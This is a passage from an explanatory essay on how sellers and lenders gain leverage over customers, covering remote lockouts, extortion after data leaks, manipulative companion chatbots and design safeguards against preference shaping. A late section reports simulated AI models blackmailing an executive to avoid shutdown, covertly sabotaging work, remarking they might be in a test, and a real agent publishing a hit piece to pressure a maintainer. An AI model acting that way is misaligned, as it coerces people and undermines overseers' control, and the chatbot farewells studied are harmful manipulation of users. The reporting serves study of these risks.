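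These terms let a seller disable a product, make it work less well, charge for features or stop supporting it. Disabling a product is sometimes a good idea. In 2016, Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phones because some were catching fire. After over 90% had been returned, it sent the remaining American phones an update that stopped them from charging.

Making a product worse is harder to detect, because owners expect old devices to slow down. Italy's competition authority fined Apple and Samsung in 2018 after ruling that they had deliberately slowed their phones.

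A company that charges for a feature can also restrict how the owner uses it. *When your car owns you* (Perzanowski, 2016) describes a $3,000 option that Tesla sold for self-driving software that wasn't ready yet. Once it was, owners would be free to share their self-driving cars with friends and family, but could earn money from them only through Tesla's network. A company can also build a restriction into the machine. The Engelberg Center at New York University recounts that Keurig's 2014 coffee machine would not brew cheaper, off-brand coffee and displayed a message telling the customer to buy Keurig's.

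Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski (2019), in *The Tethered Economy*, worry that automated enforcement will replace legal processes and leave consumers' rights worth little. A shop that thinks a customer has broken an ordinary contract may have to sue her, and she can put her side to a judge before she loses anything. If the shop can switch off her controller, she loses the use of it first and is the one who has to sue. Hoofnagle and colleagues compare the customers of such sellers to amusement park visitors, who have to buy whatever the park sells at its prices.

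Others can also use a company's power to disable products it has sold. In 2006, after TiVo sued the satellite broadcaster EchoStar for patent infringement, a Texas court ordered EchoStar to disable video recorders already owned by customers, who had done nothing wrong.

### The Revolv shutdown

The Revolv hub let people control their lights, garage doors and thermostats from a phone. Perzanowski writes in *FTC's Revolv investigation* that it cost $300 and came with a "lifetime subscription". Nest bought the company in 2014. In early 2016, Revolv told its customers in a notice published by The Next Web that it could no longer spare the resources to run the service and that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May. One owner complained that his security lights would stop reacting to motion and that his home-made system for deterring burglars while he was on holiday would stop working.

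Nest first offered to handle complaints case by case, but within a couple of weeks, after a lot of bad press, it was offering full refunds. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, investigated. The FTC (2016) was concerned that reasonable customers would not have expected the hubs to become unusable, and that the shutdown would cause them substantial harm they couldn't avoid. It took no action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest had given refunds.

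Nest used its power over the hubs, but not as leverage, because it demanded nothing from the owners in return for keeping the hubs on. In Nozick's terms, the notice was a warning. The episode showed that the power was real but had some limits. The contract gave the owners little protection, but they could embarrass a company that had other products to sell.

### Lights as security for school fees

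Lenders often ask for collateral, which they can take if the borrower doesn't repay. In rural Uganda, seizing a borrower's possessions can cost more than a small loan is worth. A lockout, which means switching off a product remotely while the user still has it, costs almost nothing and gives the borrower a strong reason to pay, although it leaves the lender with nothing to sell.

In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024) tested this in a field experiment with Fenix International, then the largest provider of solar home systems in Uganda. Its most popular system could power LED lamps and a radio and charge phones. Customers bought it in instalments, and if a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until they paid again.

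Fenix also offered cash loans for school fees to customers who had finished paying for their systems, using the same lock as security. A family that had already paid for its lights could therefore temporarily lose them if it fell behind on a school-fee loan.

A working paper also titled *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram 2021, revised 2023) gives the fullest account of the experiment. The loan was 300,000 Ugandan shillings, about $81 or 6% of an average household's annual income. Borrowers put down a deposit of 50,000 shillings, got a week of free light, and then owed 100 daily payments of 3,000 shillings. The median household paid interest equivalent to 92% a year, which is high but not unusual for small loans in Uganda.

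In May 2019 the researchers sent text messages to 27,081 eligible customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested. The researchers randomly divided these people into four groups:

- The secured group could have the loan if they accepted the lock.
- The unsecured group could have the same loan without the lock.
- The surprise group got the same offer as the secured group, but after they accepted, the researchers told them that the lock would not apply.
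- The control group got no offer, though they could still apply to Fenix themselves.

Comparisons with the surprise group separate two reasons why a lock might raise repayment. The secured and surprise groups had accepted the same offer, so higher repayment in the secured group would mean that the lock changed how borrowers behaved. The surprise and unsecured groups both ended up without a lock, so higher repayment in the surprise group would mean that the offer of a locked loan attracted more reliable borrowers.

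| | Unsecured | Secured |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the loan | 51% | 44% |
| Average share of the loan repaid after 150 days | 57% | 70% |
| Borrowers who had repaid in full after 200 days | 47% | 66% |

Full repayment rose by 19 percentage points. About two-thirds of the gain came from changed behaviour and one-third from differences in who accepted the loan. This split is less certain than the total because the part due to who accepted was not statistically significant on its own. Some people in the surprise group also heard about the change before they had paid the deposit, so the comparison was imperfect. When the researchers looked only at borrowers who had paid before hearing about it, behaviour still accounted for most of the gain.

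The lock did more than remind people to pay, since everyone got the same text reminders before and after each due date. Some borrowers could evidently afford to pay but did so only when they would otherwise lose their lights.

### The most attached borrowers

In the example of the talking figurine, the maker's power grew with the owner's attachment. The Uganda experiment is a rare test of this idea, because the researchers asked customers how much they would pay to unlock their systems for one more day. The lock raised repayment by 10 points more among customers who would pay more than the median than among those who would pay less.

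Only 3 of those 10 points came from a stronger effect on behaviour, and the other 7 came from who took the loan. The lock made customers who valued their electricity most less likely to accept a loan, but made no difference to whether everyone else accepted. People with a lot to lose seem to have avoided the risk unless they were confident of repaying.

Fenix's customers could make this judgement because they had already lived with the lock while paying for their systems, whereas the figurine's owner had to agree to the maker's terms before she became attached to it.

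### What families gained and lost

The loans helped children go to school. In a household with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised the chance that each child was enrolled from 88% to 91%. About half the households took the loan, so the effect on those that did was about twice as large and halved the share of their children who were out of school. The offers also raised school spending per child by about 26%. Six months after the loans, the researchers found no sign that borrowers were selling more possessions or suffering more financial shocks.

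The benefits for schooling were similar with and without the lock, so the children gained from the credit itself. But few companies would lend without the lock. The researchers had to promise to compensate Fenix for its extra losses on the unsecured loans, which lost 6.9% a month. The final version of the study estimated that the lock raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points a year, compared with 38 in the working paper.

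Even so, in the working paper, the locked loans lost 3.7% a month. The experiment included riskier customers and larger loans than Fenix normally allowed. Fenix's ordinary school-fee loans from the year before, which also had the lock, earned 5.1% a month. Locks therefore seem to make lending profitable only when the lender also restricts who can borrow.

The main drawback was the loss of power, with the median household with a secured loan locked out for 50 of the first 200 days. Gertler and colleagues point out that the lockout is partly a convenience, since a family can skip payments on days when it doesn't need power, and that a borrower who falls behind on a conventional secured loan may lose the collateral for good. But nobody measured on how many of the 50 days households chose to go without power.

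Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes Harima, a woman in eastern Uganda who sat in the dark after missing a payment on her solar system. She was ashamed because all her neighbours could see that she had no money. The article also reports that in a 2017 survey of 1,327 Ugandans, 63% were more interested in getting solar power after researchers explained that they could pay for it in small amounts over time. After the researchers explained that a missed payment would lock the system, only 40% were. Some people said that without lights they would have to borrow or buy kerosene, which would make it harder to catch up. Others wondered how the company would compensate them for the dark days once they had paid in full.

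These people were reacting to a description, while Fenix's customers knew the lock from experience and 44% of those offered a secured loan took it. The article was sympathetic to Harima but still described lockouts as probably necessary in the region for some time, because nobody had yet built a large solar business without them.

A lender can do some of the screening without switching off borrowers' lights. In *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2026) found that riskier borrowers were less likely to accept loans that required a cash deposit. Among borrowers who looked equally risky on paper, those who accepted such loans also repaid more. But an upfront deposit doesn't give borrowers the same daily reason to keep paying as the threat of a shutoff.

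### When a stronger lock does more harm

It might seem that the best lock is the strongest one, because it would rarely have to be used. Gertler and colleagues built a model of lending in which this can be wrong. Suppose a household values its electricity at v and owes a payment of p. The strength of the lock is λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, and a lockout destroys that fraction of the electricity's value. A household that has the money pays if

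λv ≥ p

which means that it would lose at least as much from the lockout as from paying. A household that has lost its income can't pay however strong the lock is, and it loses λv.

Take 100 invented households that each owe $6 this month:

| Households | Value of electricity to each | Half-strength lock (λ = 0.5) | Full lock (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with money | $14 | Pay | Pay |
| 10 with money | $8 | Don't pay, lose $4 each | Pay |
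| 20 without money | $12 | Can't pay, lose $6 each | Can't pay, lose $12 each |
| Total value destroyed | | $160 | $240 |

The full lock cuts the number of locked-out households from 30 to 20 but raises the total loss from $160 to $240. Families without an income bear all the extra harm. The lender collects another $60 in payments, but that money comes from the households, so it doesn't change the total.

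A stronger lock can still be worthwhile if the extra payments lead lenders to serve families they would otherwise turn away. In the model, this benefit tends to matter most when the lock starts out weak. As the lock gets stronger, a lender with no competitors can also charge its existing customers more. In one worked example, both households and society end up worse off once the lock passes a certain strength. The same can happen when lenders compete.

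The model supports temporary lockouts with some leniency, and Fenix's were at least temporary. It doesn't show how strong a real lock should be, which depends on how many people default because they can't pay. The researchers argue that families offered a locked loan should expect to be better off, since they could refuse it. But they accept that some people borrow too much because they undervalue the future, and for them a loan at 92% interest could be a mistake.

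### Cars that would not start

American lenders use a similar lock on cars, called a starter interrupt device, which lets them stop a car from starting when the borrower falls behind on payments. Gertler and colleagues report that lenders have installed these devices in more than two million vehicles, in a market that serves people with poor credit records.

USASF Servicing collected payments on car loans made by an affiliate that had 31 dealerships in the south-eastern United States. When a borrower missed a payment, USASF's policy was to make the car beep for ten seconds every time the driver turned it on or off. After four days of this, it disabled the car. It was supposed to do neither if the borrower had promised to pay.

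In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, sued USASF, alleging that the company had often broken its own rules (*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2024). The bureau alleged that USASF had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times since 2016, including at least 5,200 times when the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. It also alleged that USASF had disabled cars at least another 1,500 times after explicitly promising the borrowers that it wouldn't, and had sent more than 71,000 false warnings.

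USASF blamed programming errors, poor communication between its systems and human error. It filed for bankruptcy a few weeks after the lawsuit began and never answered the complaint, so the allegations never went to trial. The court treated them as admitted, as courts normally do in such cases. The main figures are still fairly reliable, because according to the complaint USASF had already admitted them to the CFPB.

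In its final judgment in November 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia awarded consumers $32.6 million and added a $10 million penalty. Of the consumer award, $21.25 million was for false warnings, $3.76 million was for disabled cars, and the rest was for insurance overcharges and other failings. The court had accepted expert estimates of $100 in harm for each day of false beeping and $500 for each disabled car. USASF had stopped operating by the time of the judgment. In May 2025 the CFPB set aside the full $32.6 million for the victims from its Civil Penalty Fund, which holds penalties collected from many companies.

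USASF also repossessed cars in the traditional way, and it admitted doing so wrongly 78 times. We can't tell which method had the higher error rate without knowing how often USASF used each. But sending someone to take a car away costs money and gives several people a chance to notice a mistake. A faulty program can disable thousands of cars at almost no cost to the lender, and the borrower may be the first person to notice the mistake.

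The court thought any benefit to borrowers from lower financing costs was tiny compared with the harm. This doesn't conflict with the findings from Uganda, because the court was considering only wrongful lockouts and other unlawful practices. A lock gives borrowers a reason to pay only if paying keeps the car running, which it doesn't for a driver who is locked out after paying on time.

### Debts, revenue and other demands

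A seller or lender can use the same switch for purposes that deserve very different judgements.

| Purpose | What the owner has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting a debt | Make a payment they agreed to | Solar systems in Uganda, cars in the United States |
| Raising revenue | Buy more from the company, or buy on its terms | Keurig's coffee machine, Tesla's self-driving option |
| Compelling unrelated conduct | Do something with no connection to the product or a debt | None of these cases; Sonos comes closest |

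Debt collection is the use of remote control with by far the best evidence, including a randomised experiment. Lenders also use it to secure loans for things other than the locked product. Besides Fenix's school-fee loans, Gertler and colleagues describe a Mexican telephone company, Telmex, that lends customers money to buy computers and uses their internet access as security. PayJoy first lent people money to buy smartphones and now offers them cash loans secured on the same phones. Ford has applied for a patent on a system that could turn off the air conditioning or the stereo when a driver falls behind on a car loan.

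Sellers have also used restrictions to raise revenue, though the Keurig and Tesla cases don't show how much more customers spent as a result. A restriction is harder to justify when the seller adds it after the customer has paid, as with the train shop's controller.

The speaker company Sonos came closer to the third purpose in 2017. Tusikov reports that Sonos told customers the sound systems they had already paid for might "cease to function" if they declined an updated privacy policy with new terms on their data. This looks like a threat if the speakers could have kept working under the old policy, but closer to a warning if Sonos couldn't support them without the change. Either way, the demand concerned the product itself, which makes it very different from asking someone to post a false story about a neighbour's café.

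Moving from debt collection to such a demand would take little technical change. Fenix's system kept the lights on if it had a record of payment, and the train shop's server could check for a five-star review instead. The important difference is what the owner has agreed to. Fenix's borrowers knew how much they would owe before they accepted, and a family that repaid in full owed nothing more. A train owner who posts one review can't be sure the shop won't ask for another.

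## Secrets, attachments and debts as leverage

A seller can have leverage over a buyer even when it can't switch off what she bought. It may know something she wants to hide, she may have grown attached to a product that talks to her, or she may have spent so much that she can't bring herself to leave.

### What a purchase gives away

Some purchases can reveal secrets that people would pay to hide, such as an account with Ashley Madison, a dating website for people who want affairs. In 2015 a group calling itself Impact Team hacked the company behind the site, Avid Life Media. As Trend Micro's *New Extortion Campaign Threatens Victims of the 2015 Ashley Madison Breach* (2020) recounts, the hackers threatened to release customers' data unless the company closed Ashley Madison and a similar site. The company didn't, and the hackers posted the data of millions of users.

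Other criminals soon turned to the customers. On 21 August, Krebs on Security (2015) reported that an email provider in Milwaukee was already building filters to stop rogue users from sending extortion emails. One email told people who were no longer in a relationship to think of their "social standing amongst family and friends", according to CoinDesk's *Blackmailers Demand Bitcoin from Ashley Madison Users* (2015). A man in Auckland received an email with the same wording, including a warning about the cost of a divorce lawyer. The senders didn't need to tailor the message, because the people on the leaked list already had something to fear.

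Most emails of this kind are bluffs. CPO Magazine describes a common version in which the sender quotes a password from an unrelated breach to suggest that they have hacked the recipient. People can usually ignore such emails. The Ashley Madison threats were more believable because the senders had compromising records.

Avid Life Media, the seller, held the secrets first, but these accounts don't describe it using them against its customers. Impact Team, which stole them, used them against the company. The extortionists who later wrote to customers could work from a file that anyone could find by then, so their silence gave customers much less protection.

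Suppose exposure would cost a customer $10,000, and anyone who holds the records has a 10% chance of exposing her unless she pays. If only the seller holds them, its silence is worth up to $1,000 to her. If 20 strangers hold them and act independently, her chance of exposure is about 88%. Paying one of them lowers that chance by only 1.35 percentage points, which is worth $135 to her.

A seller that keeps its records private has more leverage than someone using a public leak. But the seller also has a reputation to protect, unlike an anonymous extortionist, who can try thousands of people at once. When Krebs on Security checked the bitcoin wallet listed in one extortion email, nobody had paid into it, but the leak was only days old at the time.

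A customer can't undo an embarrassing purchase, so threats to expose it can be repeated. Ashley Madison's customers were threatened again in 2017 and in 2020. They had at least chosen to join the site, whereas a recommender's log may also record what people lingered over and never bought.

### A ransom and a screwdriver

The Cellmate, a chastity device for men from the Chinese firm Qiui, combines a secret of this kind with a remote lock that the wearer opens with a phone app. In October 2020 security researchers warned that hackers could lock the devices en masse. Qiui's founder replied that it was "simply not true" that wearers could get stuck, and the company issued a video showing how to break the device open with a screwdriver (Hong Kong Free Press, *Stuck in your smart chastity device*, 2020).

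TechRadar's *Hackers use ransomware to lock up internet-enabled chastity belts* describes how an attacker later used the flaw to demand 0.02 bitcoin, then worth about $270. A trapped wearer might have had to reveal his secret to get help, which should have made him more willing to pay. But according to Bitdefender, the attacker reportedly confirmed that nobody paid. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* lists three victims, one of whom said he wasn't wearing the device at the time, and calls it uncertain whether the attack locked anyone in.

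Using the screwdriver voided the warranty, but that was a smaller loss than paying $270. By showing customers how to free themselves, Qiui removed most of the attacker's leverage and most of any leverage it might have had itself. As with Ashley Madison, the seller had created the means of coercion and an outsider tried to use it.

### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Companion apps offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. They typically earn money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users try to leave. In three collections of real chats, 11% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, and among the longest conversations the share could exceed half. These goodbyes mean that software can often detect when a user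 is about to leave.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies, or 37%, were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies, so the rate across all 1,200 farewells was 31%. The paper's abstract calls these farewells "real", although GPT-4o wrote them and only the apps' replies were real.

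About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In 13%, the chatbot wrote as though it could physically stop the user or withhold permission to go. The audit doesn't show who was responsible for these lines. Character.ai, for instance, hosts characters that its users create, and some of those users may have written a jealous boyfriend. But a company that profits from time in the app would have little reason to make such characters less possessive.

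To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Including another experiment on chat length, the research involved more than 3,300 people.

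| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says they aren't going | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
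| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages, which started close to zero. Time in the chat rose about sixfold, to a little over a minute and a half.

De Freitas and colleagues linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that enjoyment or guilt played a part. They also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Much of the added engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave, often politely.

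The farewell that promised one more thing kept people longest and didn't make them more inclined to quit the app. It worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one. A company that tested farewells and used whichever kept people longest would choose this one, and its customers might never complain.

### Lure, pressure or threat

The chatbot's "One more thing" is a lure, and also a trick if the chatbot has nothing to add. It wasn't personalised, because everyone in the experiment got the same one. A plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" offers nothing and relies on pressure, much like the brother who makes his sister feel guilty until she lends him money.

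Neither line is a threat under the baseline test, because a user who leaves is no worse off than after any other chat. Even the grabbing of the user's arm was only described in text, and the button for ending the conversation stayed on the screen. One participant still asked, "Are you threatening me?"

The plea comes closer to a threat if the user believes the chatbot can suffer. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that such pleas appeal to people's urge to look after others. By leaving, the user would lose a source of comfort and also seem to abandon someone in need.

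The experiment gives this idea little support. The plea was the least effective of the five manipulative replies, and guilt explained none of its effect. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people with a stronger attachment. This prediction is reasonable but has yet to be tested on long-term users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists a tendency to make users feel protective among the dangers of these products, but it also offers only hypotheses about the effects.

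A company could make a real threat with one small change, such as having its app say it would erase the chatbot's memories of a user unless she upgraded her subscription. She would then stand to lose something she already had. None of the six kinds of manipulation in the audit involved such a threat.

### When the companion changes

Changes to people's existing companions show how much such a threat could hurt. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for everyone, including subscribers who had paid for it, and chatbots that had acted as lovers now answered "let's change the subject".

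In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from January and February in Reddit groups about the app. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of all posts to 0.65%. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad and found that 40 attributed the sadness to a total loss of the companion. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

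These posts don't show how common such distress was, because users who didn't mind the change had less reason to write. The researchers also surveyed 120 Replika users, who expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand or car, but less than a pet. They recruited these people through Replika's fan communities, with help from its chief executive, so the typical user may care much less.

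In March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version. An experiment with 320 users of companion apps suggests why this would help. The users imagined that an update had turned their companion cold, and they rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could restore the earlier version. Even with that option, they were worse off than if the company had changed nothing.

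A company could also charge for an option that valuable. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and users objected so strongly that it brought the old model back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says OpenAI restored it for paying users, which gave free users who were attached to the model a reason to subscribe. This doesn't show that OpenAI meant to profit from anyone's grief, since it may have charged because running an extra model costs money.

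In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of 1,482 posts about the change, or 27%, expressed some kind of relationship with the model. Many other users objected because they had lost a tool, complaining that OpenAI had taken away a carefully tuned part of their work without warning.

Here users' attachment also worked against the company. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's worry that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its withdrawal, even if there are good reasons to withdraw it. Users' resistance succeeded at first, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

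*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that some people who lose a chatbot companion describe grief comparable to losing a person, and that no platform has designed an ending for these relationships. Replika and OpenAI showed unintentionally that they had the power to demand something unrelated from users who wanted their companion back, though neither company did so.

### Money already spent

Replika also shows how spending can make it costly to leave. A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, about the price of 15 months. When the company removed erotic roleplay, monthly subscribers could cancel and stop paying, but lifetime subscribers had no future payments to withhold. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

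Strictly speaking, money she can't get back shouldn't affect her decision, but by leaving she would also lose the months of service she had paid for and any traits or clothes she had bought for her companion. The conversations that made the companion familiar would be hard to replace too. Wu cites a 2016 argument that people who can't take their data elsewhere have less power to negotiate when a service changes or raises its price.

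Lifetime subscribers tended to feel closer to their companions than other users. Spending may have strengthened the bond, but people with a strong bond are also more likely to buy a lifetime subscription. The Reddit posts show that customers cared about the money they had spent, but they don't show how many stayed because of it.

A debt gives the seller a hold over the customer that should end once she has paid. That hold can work without a lock, as it did for nearly half of the Ugandan families with unsecured loans. A debt becomes more like the figurine maker's hold if the lender can keep adding charges or will accept a favour instead of money.

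### Blackmail by a model

In all these cases a person decided what to demand. In 2025, Anthropic placed its own and other developers' models in simulated workplaces to test whether an AI system might use such leverage without being told to. In one scenario, a model facing shutdown had access to compromising information about a fictional executive, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail. The researchers had supplied both the motive and the secret, so the results don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

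In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's models had done it. They mainly blame a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats and seldom showed a model acting on its own with software tools. They think the model treated the unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, a model misbehaved more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

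Training on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, worked equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

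Outside researchers have rerun the blackmail scenario on newer models. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), the models refused when they reasoned in the usual way, though the researchers tested each model only a few times. With the paper's own reasoning method, replies often hit the length limit before the model finished refusing.

These refusals are encouraging, but newer models may recognise the scenario because it is now famous. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated the scenario's publication.

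Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for other kinds of misconduct in simulations with models from six developers. Some models secretly altered work they objected to, helped a user hide a fraud or coached someone to disclose confidential information. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had searched for situations that would make particular models fail.

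A milder form of pressure has occurred outside a simulation. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh regards this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. It failed, and the agent later apologised.

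The agent's anonymous operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. In a later account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI.

The agent published its accusations straight away instead of threatening to, so this was not blackmail. It also had no secret to use, only Shambaugh's public record and some details it had made up. A shopping assistant that could read its user's order history might have a real secret to use.

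## Safeguards in design and law

Engineers and lawmakers can try to stop the train shop from turning a casual buyer into a collector, from steering her with a well-chosen offer, or from threatening to switch off her controller. Safeguards at the first of these stages could prevent the most harm, but they require someone to decide which changes in a person's tastes are acceptable. Lockouts and threats are much easier to define, so rules against them are easier to write.

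### Removing the reward for shaping

The simplest design safeguard is a short horizon, meaning that the algorithm optimizes only for near-term results. This doesn't prevent clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. A company also reintroduces the long horizon if it keeps whichever design raises retention.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to keep the long horizon without rewarding the system for changing people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's preferences are a good example. Ordinary training chooses the action *a* that maximises

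U(a, Z(a))

where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the customer's tastes after that action. A path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action, such as showing the ordinary page. The system still counts what its action earns directly, but it calculates those earnings as if the customer's tastes had developed as they would have under the default.

Over six weeks, the train shop earned £24 from the ordinary page and £33 from starting with cheap wagons, because the buyer had become a collector by week four. If the calculation keeps her tastes at "casual", starting with cheap wagons earns £1 a week for three weeks and £4 a week after that. The total is £15, which is less than the £24 from the ordinary page.

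The system can still respond to tastes that change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1, but if the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, if a customer's grandson gives her a train set and she comes to love it, the shop can sell her wagons.

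The researchers tested the method on the toy news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The method slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Users in that simulation grow fonder of whatever they see, so even a recommender that picked at random changed their interests somewhat.

Path-specific objectives make a system safe only if its side effects are harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their example, the content that most interests a user is also radicalising, so a recommender would show it to him even with no incentive to radicalise anyone. The method also requires knowing how tastes would have developed under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments can't establish this without further assumptions, so a real shop would have to use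 a simulation or a rough rule, such as treating each customer's tastes as fixed at their starting point.

### Limiting how far tastes may drift

Another approach restricts the change itself. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tried in 2022 made shifts in preference costly to the system, while *Constructive Alignment* proposes fixed limits. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and calls the gap at time *t* Δ(t). The system must then satisfy two conditions:

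Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time *t*

B is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and δ is a cap on the gap at any one time.

Suppose the shop measures interest in trains each week on a 100-point scale, with a budget of 250 and a cap of 20. A craze that raises a customer's interest by 60 points for four weeks uses 240 points of the budget. A lasting rise of 5 points uses 260 over a year, which exceeds it. The budget therefore restricts small, lasting changes more than short, intense ones, though the cap would stop the craze. The paper describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a jump of 20 points in one week would be allowed.

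The limits can also miss large changes in a few people. If starter items have a 4% chance of raising a buyer's interest by 60 points and otherwise do nothing, the expected gap is only 2.4 points. The shop could turn 400 of its 10,000 buyers into collectors without breaking either limit. To prevent this, it would need to apply the limits to what happened to each person as well as to the average.

*Constructive Alignment* reports no experiments and does not settle which baseline to use, how to measure distance or how large the limits should be. It suggests that the right baseline depends on the setting, so teaching software, for example, might have to match the influence of a human tutor. It also acknowledges that how a person would have developed on their own is a poor baseline for someone whose existing path includes addiction, since helping that person means changing what they want.

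The paper adds other constraints, including one on later regret. The system has failed if the customer looks back at the end of the year and would have preferred a different course. This test comes closer to what matters about the trains, but the collector would be looking back with opinions the shop helped to form.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight objectives that a designer might give a system that can change people.

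| Objective | Which preferences score the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those they end up with | Ignores what they wanted before the system changed them |
| Initial | Those they started with | Can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward bad influence |
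| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided the system doesn't alter how they evolve | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, one step at a time | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits nothing except doing nothing |

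A system that scores everything by a person's initial preferences can still change those preferences and harm the person, even though it appears to gain nothing from changing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. His preferences then change, and he is miserable because he hates being a poet. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original preferences.

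The last objective in the table avoids such cases. It allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could reach. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition. The rule would also forbid piano lessons for a child who hates them now but would later love them.

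Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They use small invented examples to prove that none of the objectives is safe everywhere, though one might still work well in a particular shop. They also assume that the designer knows exactly what people want and how those wants change, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends and children in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

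### Asking people how they want to change

Two customers may see the same pages and develop the same love of trains, but only one may be glad of it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that studying causes will never distinguish these cases. They criticise path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty because both leave out meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about what to prefer.

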